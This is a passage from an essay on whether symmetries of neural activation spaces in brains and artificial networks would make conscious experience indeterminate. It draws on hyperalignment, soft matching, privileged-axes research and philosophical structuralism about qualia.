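The matrix W holds the connection strengths, r the neurons' firing rates and u the sensory input, so the neurons' total inputs are Wr + u. If P is the permutation matrix for a new numbering of the neurons, the rates become Pr, the sensory input Pu and the connection matrix PWPᵀ. P appears on both sides of W because the same neurons send and receive signals. The new totals are PWPᵀPr + Pu, which equals P(Wr + u), the old totals in the new order. Real neurons respond to their inputs in different ways, but each keeps its own way of responding under its new number, so the renumbered brain does exactly what it did before.

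A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the number of ways to order them has roughly 900 billion digits, compared with 1,167 digits for a layer of 512 neurons. If function-preserving reorderings made experience indeterminate, a person's experience would be more indeterminate than any machine's.

Renumbering the neurons is an automorphism of the brain only if it leaves the connection matrix unchanged, so that PWPᵀ = W. Swapping two neurons with exactly the same connections would meet this condition, like swapping Kent's twin sub-networks, but growth and learning make such duplicates very unlikely. The best large-scale candidate is probably swapping the brain's left and right halves, which are roughly mirror images. Even they don't match closely, since in most people the left half handles more language processing.

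A rotation would mix the neurons' firing rates. It isn't a symmetry of this model, just as it isn't one of a ReLU layer, because each neuron responds to its own total input and its rate can't fall below zero. The limits that intertwiner groups set on the symmetries of artificial layers therefore apply to brains too, as far as real neurons resemble the model.

### Rotating one person's responses onto another's

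Neuroscientists nevertheless often rotate brain data. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues introduced one way of doing this, called hyperalignment, in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space* (2011). They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and recorded activity in 1,000 voxels of the ventral temporal cortex, a region that helps people recognise objects. A voxel is a small block of tissue containing many neurons. At each of 2,205 moments in the film, a person's activity was a point in a space with one axis per voxel.

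The researchers brought these spaces into agreement with Procrustes rotations, using the film to determine which points corresponded:

1. They rotated the second person's points to lie as close as possible to the first person's at the same moments, then averaged the two.
2. They rotated each further person's points onto the average of the people before.
3. They repeated the fitting against the average of the whole group, recalculated that average, and fitted one final rotation for each person.

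To test the result, they tried to identify what a person was seeing from other people's brain activity. For the film, they fitted the rotations to one half, then tried to pick out 18-second segments of the other half from more than 1,000 alternatives.

| What the person saw | Chance | Matched by anatomy | Hyperaligned | Using the same person's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | Under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | – |
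| Seven kinds of faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After hyperalignment, other people's data were as useful for recognising faces, objects and animals as the person's own. But the rotation has to be fitted to varied material. Haxby and colleagues got 65.8% accuracy on the film when they fitted the rotation to the film, but only 17.6% for the same people when they fitted it to the still pictures of faces and objects.

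McCann used the same calculation to align the residual streams of separately trained transformers. An engineer can rotate a transformer's residual stream, along with all the weights that read from or write to it, and the model still works. But hyperalignment rotates only a record of measured patterns, without changing any synapses to match, and in the firing-rate model no adjustment of the synapses could compensate for the rotation.

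The rotations between people are also much less random than McCann's. Haxby and colleagues identified 32% of film segments by matching only voxels in the same anatomical location, which would be impossible if each brain had its own random axes. This works partly because voxels have locations and brains share a layout, with areas that respond to faces or places in roughly the same spots. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such layout.

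As with the transformers, a rotation that aligns one brain well with another is not an automorphism of either. Hyperalignment can't detect automorphisms because it starts with the correct pairing of moments. The colour study by Kawakita and colleagues is better evidence for premise 5 (that human quality spaces have few automorphisms), because its method had to find the pairing of colours.

*Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a whole-cortex version of hyperalignment that goes beyond rotation by moving information between neighbouring patches. This raised the average correlation between different people's similarity matrices, measured patch by patch, from 0.21 to 0.32. Noise in the scans must explain some of the remaining disagreement, but people's representations may well differ in geometry as well as orientation.

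According to the 2020 article, brains share the geometry of their activity patterns, and the properties of single locations are "mutable and secondary". If this description were complete, cortex would have no privileged axes, like an idealised residual stream.

### Scoring agreement neuron by neuron

To find out whether the axes matter, researchers need a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but not a rotation. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, start from tuning curves. A neuron's tuning curve is the list of its responses to all the stimuli. If one network has neurons with tuning curves xᵢ and another has neurons with tuning curves yⱼ, the squared soft matching distance is the smallest possible value of

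Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of the total matching that pairs neuron i with neuron j. Within each network, every neuron must receive an equal share. When the networks have the same number of neurons, the best solution pairs them one to one. When the numbers differ, a neuron can divide its share among several neurons in the other network.

In the earlier ReLU example, the hidden states are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the first neuron's tuning curve is (1, 0, 1) and the second's is (0, 1, 1). Swapping the neurons gives a soft matching distance of 0 from the original. Rotating the states by 45 degrees gives tuning curves of (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 1.41), and the best pairing of neurons gives a distance of 1.08. The similarity matrix is the same for the original, swapped and rotated states.

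Equal shares prevent a large network from seeming similar to every other network. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, X's neurons are uncorrelated with Y's, and Z contains copies of all six. If each neuron in X and Y could choose its best partner in Z freely, both networks would match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 50% with Z.

Khosla and Williams used a correlation version of the measure to test two hypotheses about image classifiers. If training gives each network arbitrary axes, rotating one network should make no systematic difference to its agreement with another, because their axes are already unrelated. If training leads networks to similar axes, rotation should reduce the agreement. They applied a random rotation Q gradually, raising it to a power α that increased from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation). Agreement fell steadily as α rose, in both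 early and late layers. This happened both when the networks differed only in their random starting weights and when they had different designs or training images.

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared pairs of larger networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. They matched the neurons one to one, before and after a random rotation. The table shows the lowest and highest average correlations across each network's layers.

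| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 |

The axes matter, but these networks only partly share them. When Kapoor and colleagues allowed any rotation instead of only permutations, agreement was higher, and almost as high as when they allowed any linear map. The scores for rotated axes are also well above zero, probably because a few strong patterns dominate many layers and would show up in any mixture of neurons.

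### Privileged axes in cortex

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to several brain systems and several kinds of recording in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found axes that were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also report that with these axes, fewer neurons need to be active, connections to later stages require fewer resources, and the system generalises better under biologically realistic constraints.

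This contradicts the idea that only the geometry of brain activity matters. In fMRI data, however, an axis is a voxel, so agreement between axes could reflect where similar neurons cluster rather than what single neurons do. *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Kar, 2025) compares neural responses in eight macaques, which saw 640 images for a tenth of a second each. Matching responses one-to-one between animals had some success but was far from complete. Predicting each response in one monkey from a linear combination of many responses in another still explained only about 60% of the variance, after a correction for the limited number of recordings. Monkeys therefore seem to share some of their axes, and a rotation cannot account for all the remaining differences between them.

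Cortex has special axes for faces, places and food. The importance of these things to people may not explain this, because artificial networks also develop neurons that respond to particular categories, and those categories don't matter to the networks. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a different explanation, that certain axes make a task easier for a network whose activation functions act on each neuron separately.

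They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs to classify CIFAR-10 images, using 20 passes through the data. The same training also made one layer of each network either as similar as possible to the matching layer of a reference network or as different as possible, as measured by soft matching. For every layer, the networks trained to be similar classified images more accurately than those trained to be different (p < 10⁻⁴), and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

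The result fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. A network can lower its soft matching score by rotating its axes or by changing its geometry, and changing the geometry could discard information that the task requires. Imitating a trained network may also help simply because that network has already learned the task. A cleaner experiment would hold the similarity matrix fixed and vary only the axes.

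### When a hard task forces the axes to agree

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why separate networks might end up with the same axes. It defines two networks as weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's totals into the other's for every input without merging distinct states. This allows rotation and stretching. The networks are strongly aligned if each neuron's total in one is a multiple of some neuron's total in the other, which allows only reordering and rescaling.

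The theorem concerns neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its total crosses zero on some inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight. The hardness of a task, m, is the fewest used neurons with which a network of the given design can reach a given loss. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the earlier layer of the first network has d neurons, a fraction of at least m/d of those neurons must have a match in the second network. If the layer has 100 neurons and the task requires 80, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must have a match.

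The proof relies on the bend in ReLU's graph at zero. The earlier toy network, with activations max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), has an output whose slope changes from 0 to 2 at x = 0 and from 2 to −1 at x = 1. An affine map can stretch or tilt this graph, but it cannot remove a bend or move it to another input. Any network whose output is weakly aligned with this one must therefore have a neuron whose total is zero at x = 0 and another whose total is zero at x = 1. With more inputs, the bends lie along surfaces, and each surface identifies one neuron up to scale. A similar proof for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, uses curvature instead of bends.

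Yamins and Nayebi also prove that alignment at the last layer alone can be enough. It then spreads backwards through the network, one layer at a time, in a process they call "zippering". This requires further assumptions:

- Both networks are minimal, which means roughly that no neuron in a layer is redundant.
- Their weights do not belong to a set of exceptional cases. This set has zero volume among all possible weights, but training does not choose weights uniformly, so it could in principle lead there.
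- If the agreement at the last layer is only approximate, small changes in a layer's totals must not disappear in the next layer.

In the approximate case, the error can grow by some factor at each step backwards. The guarantee depends on the squares of these factors multiplied together, so a factor of 2 at each of five layers would weaken it about a thousandfold. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the factors for any real network.

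We don't know whether brains meet these assumptions. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal networks because they save energy, but brains may also benefit from spare neurons that protect them against damage. Kar's figure of 60% suggests that even two monkeys are not weakly aligned in the exact sense. The overlap between brains and machines may be narrower still. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, found that most dimensions of image networks are specific to one network, and that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly lowered its similarity to human visual cortex.

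There is also some doubt that hard tasks make networks agree. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the agreement between image classifiers appeared during the first pass through the data, well before their accuracy levelled off. They attribute it mainly to the shared images and designs. This suggests that something other than the difficulty of the task may cause much of the agreement. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover when networks align.

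Two networks that share the same axes can still differ in the distances between their states, because they can have different numbers of copies of each axis, like the duplicated neurons that Theiss and colleagues studied. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing the extra copies to recover a core geometry that the task determines.

The theorem's reasoning seems to extend to automorphisms if we compare a network with itself after shuffling its inputs. Suppose the shuffle rotates the totals in one layer and again in the next. The rotation must then carry bends to bends, and therefore used neurons to used neurons. The four direction neurons described by Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth are a simple case. Turning every stimulus by 90 degrees passes each neuron's activity to its neighbour, so later layers can preserve the symmetry. Turning every stimulus by 45 degrees also rotates the four totals, but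 it moves the bends halfway between their old places, so a later layer that uses all four neurons will generally lose the symmetry. This restriction arises because neurons respond separately, so it applies to cortex as much as to an artificial layer.

### Cortex, vision networks and the residual stream

It is therefore more useful to compare designs than to compare brains with machines in general. In both the cortex and a convolutional image network, neurons can be renumbered freely, but their activity can't be rotated without changing what the system does. The axes also match between one brain and another, and between one such network and another, more than expected by chance, though far from completely.

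Yamins and Nayebi find that their argument applies only partly to transformers. It holds for the hidden neurons inside each layer and, in a modified form, for attention heads. It fails for the residual stream, where two models' representations can be related by an affine map without sharing any axes. The special coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream seem to come largely from the optimizer.

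Khosla and Williams have some evidence that this difference matters when researchers compare machines with brains. They used scans of four people who each saw 1,000 images three times. Convolutional networks and vision transformers scored similarly under a linear fit, but soft matching scored the convolutional networks higher as models of the ventral stream, the pathway that includes the region Haxby and colleagues studied. Transformers would be expected to score lower if the researchers took their states from a stream with arbitrary axes, although the two designs also process images differently.

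Premise 4 claims that machines' activation spaces have many automorphisms. The stream's extra freedom supports this premise only if the structure includes the whole vector space and not just the occupied states. On that reading, the stream has a continuous range of rotations that cortex lacks, but a human colour space built by Clark's method would have one too.

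## Whether interchangeable qualities would be indeterminate

Real systems may have few exact automorphisms among the states they occupy, but premise 2 concerns what would follow if a system had them. Suppose a machine can have only three experiences, A, B and C, each at distance 1 from the other two. All six rearrangements preserve the distances. Premise 2 implies that there is no fact about which quality belongs to which position.

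People may be unable to answer a question for several reasons. If a coin has rolled under a heavy cupboard, one side is up, but nobody knows which. This is ignorance. If a shade lies halfway between red and orange, the shade is definite, but it may be unclear whether to call it red. This is vagueness in the word "red". The question of how many hairs Hamlet had makes sense, but there is no fact to answer it, because Shakespeare's play doesn't settle it. Asking what time of day it is on the Sun makes no sense, because times of day depend on where the Sun is in the sky.

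Premise 2 requires the machine's qualities to be like Hamlet's hairs.

### What two people can refer to in common

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019), the most detailed work on automorphisms and experience, starts from the problem of comparing two people's experiences. Kleiner calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method can establish whether two people share it. His main example is colour qualities. Two people may both call the sky "blue", receive the same wavelengths and have similar brain activity, but this does not show that the sky looks the same to both. They can, however, compare the relations among their colours. Each person can therefore label their own qualities in any way that respects these shared relations, and the automorphism group describes exactly this freedom. As a result, two people can refer in common only to an orbit of this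 group, not to a single quality within it.

If the machine reports "A", a listener learns only that it is having one of its three experiences. Longer reports convey more. The nine possible reports of two experiences in a row fall into two orbits, one containing the three reports in which the quality repeats and the other containing the six in which it changes. The 27 possible reports of three experiences fall into five orbits. The listener can learn when the quality changed and whether an earlier one came back, but never which quality it was.

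Kleiner suggests that some sequences might be unambiguous, which would make the labels in them unambiguous too. This can't work, because a sequence is unambiguous only if every automorphism maps each of its labels to itself, in which case those labels were already unambiguous.

None of this implies that the facts are missing. Kleiner holds that there is a fact about which member of an orbit a person experiences, and wants science to be able to address it. He proposes theories that link experiences to physical states and stay the same when the labels change, much as general relativity stays the same when the coordinates change. A theory of our machine could state that one physical state always comes with one quality and another state with a different quality, even though no outsider could name either. In the abstract of his talk *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*,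 Kleiner describes this as making private language accessible to science.

So his result is about reference, and reference can fail even when there is a definite fact. For example, no one could explain by radio which hand is the left one using only distances and angles, because a mirror image has the same distances and angles, yet the listener still has a left hand. Human experience of left and right may itself be a quality space with this kind of symmetry.

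Liu (2024), in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia*, goes further and denies that qualities exist apart from their roles. Liu draws a comparison with a puzzle in general relativity. Smoothly shifting the fields in some region onto different points of spacetime gives another solution to the equations. If each point had an identity of its own, the theory would fail to determine what happens where. A common response is that the two solutions describe the same world. On Liu's view, exchanging the qualities in positions A and B would likewise give the same experiences under another description. The question about A would then be like the question about the time on the Sun, and the machine's experience would not be indeterminate.

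### Creatures with inverted qualities

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thought that qualities could be definite even if their relations did not reveal them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted in 1975 that human colours might be too irregular to be exchanged undetectably. But we know from photographs and films what it is like to see only black, white and grey, and those shades can be reversed while keeping their order. Ned Block later argued that human irregularities hardly matter, because it is enough that symmetrical creatures could exist, such as people who find it as natural to have a name for light green as for light red.

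Applied to our machine, the argument is that two copies could match in all their relations and behaviour even if one had in position A the quality that the other had in position B. Each copy's qualities would be definite, but we would not know what they were.

The main question is whether two such copies are possible. One defense of this possibility starts with a change inside a single creature. Suppose A and B trade places overnight, so that tomatoes now look the way leaves used to look. The creature would notice, so the exchange must be a real change. It then seems that two creatures could differ in the same way from birth.

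A structuralist can accept the overnight change and still reject the difference between creatures. The creature notices that tomatoes look different today from how they looked yesterday, which is a relation between two of its own experiences. The sequences "A, then A" and "A, then B" belong to different orbits. Two creatures with no shared memory have no such relation between their experiences. Anyone who claims that their qualities still differ is assuming what structuralists deny.

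The encyclopedia also mentions a more radical response from Hilbert and Kalderon, who argue that every possible quality space is asymmetrical. If they are right, our machine is impossible as described. Either it has fewer than three qualities, or we have overlooked some relation among them.

People who reject structuralism can answer the argument about machines by saying that qualities are intrinsic, meaning that an experience has its quality in itself and not through its relations. Kleiner points out that intrinsic qualities are compatible with symmetrical structures. The symmetry means only that structure alone can't single out each quality. On this view, structure doesn't make A the quality it is, so A isn't indeterminate just because structure doesn't distinguish it from B.

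This reply also removes any advantage people have over machines. In the comments under *Inverting qualia with group theory*, a reader imagines two worlds with the same physics and the same relations among colours. The red region of colour space has the intrinsic quality R in one world and a different quality, R′, in the other. R′ need not be the quality that anyone experiences as green, so the example doesn't require an automorphism of colour space. If such worlds are possible, the uneven shape of human colour space doesn't determine what red is like either.

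Taylor, who wrote the post, objects that two physically identical twins with different qualities could never discover the difference, even by joining their visual systems. That is a good reason to doubt that the difference is useful in science. But people who believe in intrinsic qualities already accept that the difference would be undetectable, so the objection is unlikely to persuade them.

### Which relations belong to experience

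The mathematician Max Newman raised an older objection to structuralism in 1928. If we say only that some relation makes A, B and C equally far apart, we have said little more than that there are three of them, because we could define such a relation over any three things, such as a spoon, a Tuesday and the number 7. Kleiner explains in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* that this objection threatens two kinds of structuralism about experience: the view that structure is all we can know, and the view that structure is all there is. Only the second could support premise 2, because the first is about the limits of our knowledge.

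With people, we can avoid the problem by pointing to the relation we mean, such as the similarity between two colours in front of us. Kleiner argues that pointing doesn't work with language models, because they don't use words as we do. His solution relies on a definition he developed with Tim Ludwig.

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, begin with a looser condition that they find in earlier work, on which a structure belongs to experience if its elements are aspects of experience, such as colour qualities, and it obeys its own axioms. This condition admits far too many structures. For example, an alphabetical ordering of the machine's qualities would meet it, because the ordering obeys the axioms for an order. The ordering's only automorphism is the identity, so listing the qualities alphabetically would be enough to remove the machine's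 symmetry.

They therefore also require that, for each relation in the structure, the experience contain some aspect that changes exactly when the relation is not preserved. In their example, a person sees three coloured chips, one of which is a reference, and experiences the left chip as less similar to the reference than the right one. If these two chips exchange colours, the order of similarity reverses, and so does the experienced comparison. If both change colour but the order of similarity stays the same, so does the experienced comparison. The relation "less similar to the reference than" therefore belongs to the experience.

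The alphabetical order fails this test, because nothing in the machine's experience would change if we reordered the alphabet. The test also prevents us from creating symmetries by ignoring relations, because an automorphism counts only if it preserves every relation that the experience contains. If a person experiences fine differences in similarity, a record of only each colour's nearest neighbour leaves out part of the structure, and any extra automorphisms result from that omission.

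Experience may not contain numerical distances. Kleiner notes that people can tell which of two distances is larger but not their exact sizes. For a finite set of qualities, the symmetries are the same with or without numerical distances. A rearrangement that preserves the order of the distances must map the shortest distance to the shortest, the next shortest to the next, and so on, so it also preserves the distances themselves.

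Kleiner and Ludwig also argue that if two structures are incompatible, some automorphism of one is not an automorphism of the other. This seems too strong. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C contradict each other, yet the identity is the only automorphism of each. Even with a complete list of a system's symmetries, we could not tell which relations its experience contained.

An engineer can change the distances in a ReLU layer by rescaling neurons. In principle, the definition tells us which distances matter, namely those that match experienced similarity. In practice, we would need to know which aspects of the machine's experience changed from one state to another, and nobody knows how to find that out or whether the machine has any experience. This is a serious problem for premise 3, that we can read the structure of the experience off the activation space.

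### The two square roots of −1

Suppose, though, that the machine's experience contains exactly three equal similarities and no other relations. Mathematics has familiar cases of this kind, such as the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Exchanging them everywhere, so that a + bi becomes a − bi, preserves all sums and products. The exchange is an automorphism of the complex numbers, so no algebraic property distinguishes i from −i.

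Structuralists about mathematics hold that numbers are just positions in a structure. In 2001 the philosopher Jukka Keränen argued that this view has an identity problem. Structuralists need to explain why i and −i are two numbers, but they can appeal only to structural properties, which the two share. If things that share all their properties are one thing, then i equals −i and 2i equals 0, which is false.

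James Ladyman, building on work by Willard Quine and Simon Saunders, replied that i and −i are weakly discernible. Two things are weakly discernible if some relation holds between them that neither has to itself. Here the relation is "adds up to zero with", since i plus −i is zero but neither number plus itself is. So the structure contains two square roots of −1, although nothing in it singles out either one. The machine's positions are weakly discernible too, because each is at distance 1 from the others and 0 from itself.

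Critics reply that a relation can hold between two things only if there are already two, so it can't explain why there are two. Some structures, such as a graph of two points with no line between them, also have no suitable relation. One alternative is to say that distinctness needs no explanation. *Chasing Individuation* (Zalamea 2016), a thesis on the mathematics of physics, treats identity within a structure as primitive. Both views allow distinct positions to share every structural property except being the particular positions they are.

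A structuralist can therefore say that A, B and C are three qualities of one kind. They are distinct, because only qualities experienced as identical have a distance of 0, and the machine would experience a contrast if it had A and B side by side. But a complete description of any one of them is "one of three equally different qualities". With distances of 1, 1 and 1.5 there would be two kinds, and with 1, 1.2 and 1.5 there would be three. The symmetrical machine's experience has fewer kinds of quality, but it is not indeterminate, just as i is not an indeterminate number.

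This view has an awkward consequence for comparisons between machines. Suppose a second, identical machine is having an experience X, which matches both A and B in structure. If a structural match were enough for having the same quality, A and B would be the same quality, and they aren't. The structuralist has to say that X is of the same kind as A and B, and that there is no further question about which of them it is. Sameness of quality would then make sense within one mind but not between two, much as passengers on different trains can have the same sort of seat but not the same seat.

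Premise 2 seems to need two incompatible views of qualities. "Which quality is in position A?" is a real question only if qualities are something more than positions, but it lacks an answer only if there is nothing more than positions to provide one. People who believe in intrinsic qualities think the question has an answer that we can't find, while a consistent structuralist thinks it isn't a real question.

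A defender of premise 2 could use human qualities as the standard and ask whether A is like human red, green or blue. If those three were equally far apart, six translations would fit equally well, and there might be no fact about which was right. This is the most plausible form of the claim, but it leaves only a comparison between two minds indeterminate. It also conflicts with the whole-structure view, on which human red depends on the rest of human colour space. On that view, a machine with only three qualities has none of the human ones, so A is like none of them.

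### Inputs and outputs

Another response to premise 2 is that the three positions are never the whole system. In the example from Paßler and Doerig, a space for colour and a space for emotion have the same form. In their view, the computational context settles which is which. This context consists of what feeds signals into each space and what later stages do with them. The neurons behind the two spaces could trade roles if each group received the other's connections.

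Their example concerns two whole spaces, but the reasoning also applies to positions within one space. A, B and C are no longer interchangeable if the structure includes their different effects, as with the states that led to "stop", "wait" and "go", or their different causes, such as red, green and blue lights.

Only some connections can settle which quality is which. Paßler and Doerig point out that painting neurons different colours would not affect the brain's processing, because no later stage responds to a cell's colour. Similarly, when engineers label one of a classifier's outputs "cat" and another "truck", nothing in the network changes. Kanai likewise insists, in the talk on AI-PHI, that differences in quality must come from a network's intrinsic properties and not from labels that outsiders attach.

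The labels of a fully collapsed image classifier therefore don't help break the symmetry, and only its earlier layers do. A language model's outputs can also break the symmetry when it generates text, because each token becomes part of its next input. Different tokens therefore affect the model differently, whatever they are called. In the ideal network that adds modulo 113, identifying answers with inputs reduced the automorphisms from 226 to 2. A robot's outputs also differ without labels, since moving an arm and sounding a horn have different consequences.

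Human bodies break symmetries in similar ways. Red is the colour of blood and of much ripe fruit, and seeing it can lead to different actions and feelings from seeing green. The important difference is therefore how richly a system is connected, and machines vary in this. A classifier that only prints a category number has few connections that could distinguish its states, while a robot with cameras, motors and a memory has many. Kent's device with twin sub-networks would keep its symmetry only if its sensors and outputs were also arranged as twins.

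This response works only if the context helps make a quality what it is, rather than just giving us a way to label it. Kleiner makes a related point about colour science, which ties each colour label to a particular mixture of light. This makes the labels unique, but it doesn't show that the same mixture looks the same to two people. Anyone who believes in intrinsic qualities will say the same about labels tied to any inputs or outputs.

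A structuralist who includes the context also has to accept some surprising results. If we rewired only the later stages, A could feel different even though the activity in its own layer had not changed. Someone who grew up with blue stop signs might experience blue slightly differently from the rest of us. These results are tolerable, and the whole-structure view already has similar implications about removing distant regions of a quality space.

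The context can also remove relations. Paßler and Doerig count a relation only if later stages use it. A honeybee's dance indicates the distance to nectar, and similar dances indicate similar distances. But bees follow one dance at a time and don't compare dances, so the relations among dances play no role. If nothing in our machine compared A with B, the distance between them would not count. The machine could also use a difference without experiencing it, so this criterion might select different relations from Kleiner and Ludwig's, and therefore different automorphisms.

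### Degrees of indeterminacy and near-symmetries

Anyone who still accepts premise 2 needs a way to tell whether one experience is less determinate than another, because the argument's conclusion is comparative. An obvious measure for a single quality is the size of its orbit. Taking the base-2 logarithm expresses this in bits, as in Lässig's entropy measure. Another measure is the number of automorphisms, which is the number of ways to assign all the qualities at once.

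| Structure | Orbit size | Bits for one quality | Automorphisms | Bits for all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three qualities, distances 1, 1, 1.5 | 1 for A, 2 for B and C | 0 for A, 1 for B and C | 2 | 1 |
| Three equidistant qualities | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Ten equidistant qualities | 10 | 3.32 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Evenly spaced ring of 113 | 113 | 6.82 | 226 | 7.82 |

The two measures rank the last two rows differently. A single quality on the ring has more alternatives than one of the ten equidistant qualities. But settling one position on the ring leaves only a choice between two directions, while settling one of the ten equidistant qualities leaves 362,880 ways to arrange the other nine. "Less determinate" therefore has no single meaning, even for perfectly symmetrical structures. The bits are also easier to interpret if there is a fact that an observer doesn't know, because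 they then measure how much information the observer lacks. If there is no such fact, they only count the alternatives that the structure doesn't rule out.

Real systems have near-symmetries, so these matter more than exact symmetries, but they are also harder to judge. If only exact automorphisms count, three qualities are all indeterminate when the distances between them are 1, 1 and 1, but none is when the distances are 1, 1.001 and 1.002. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could make an experience definite. Under this rule, premise 4 is also almost certainly false of the occupied states of every network discussed so far.

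We could instead ignore differences below some tolerance, but then A could be interchangeable with B, and B with C, without A being interchangeable with C. Suppose the distance AB is 1, AC is 1.1 and BC is 1.2, and we ignore changes of up to 0.15. Exchanging A and B changes two of the distances by 0.1, as does exchanging B and C, so both pairs count as interchangeable. But exchanging A and C changes two distances by 0.2, and no other permitted rearrangement moves A to C's position. This can't happen with exact automorphisms, because performing one after another is also an automorphism.

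A tolerance seems to produce something more like vagueness than an absence of fact. Any exact cut-off would be arbitrary, so it may be unclear whether A and C belong to one kind, just as it may be unclear whether a shade is red. The three distances are still definite, and a structuralist can say that the qualities are too.

The least arbitrary tolerance would be the smallest difference that the rest of the system can detect, which fits the requirement that later stages use a relation. A digital network can usually repeat a calculation with the same result, so a difference of a thousandth can reliably affect later steps unless rounding removes it. In a brain, random variation in firing could hide a difference of that size. If a brain and a digital network had equally irregular similarity matrices, the brain might therefore have more qualities interchangeable for practical purposes.
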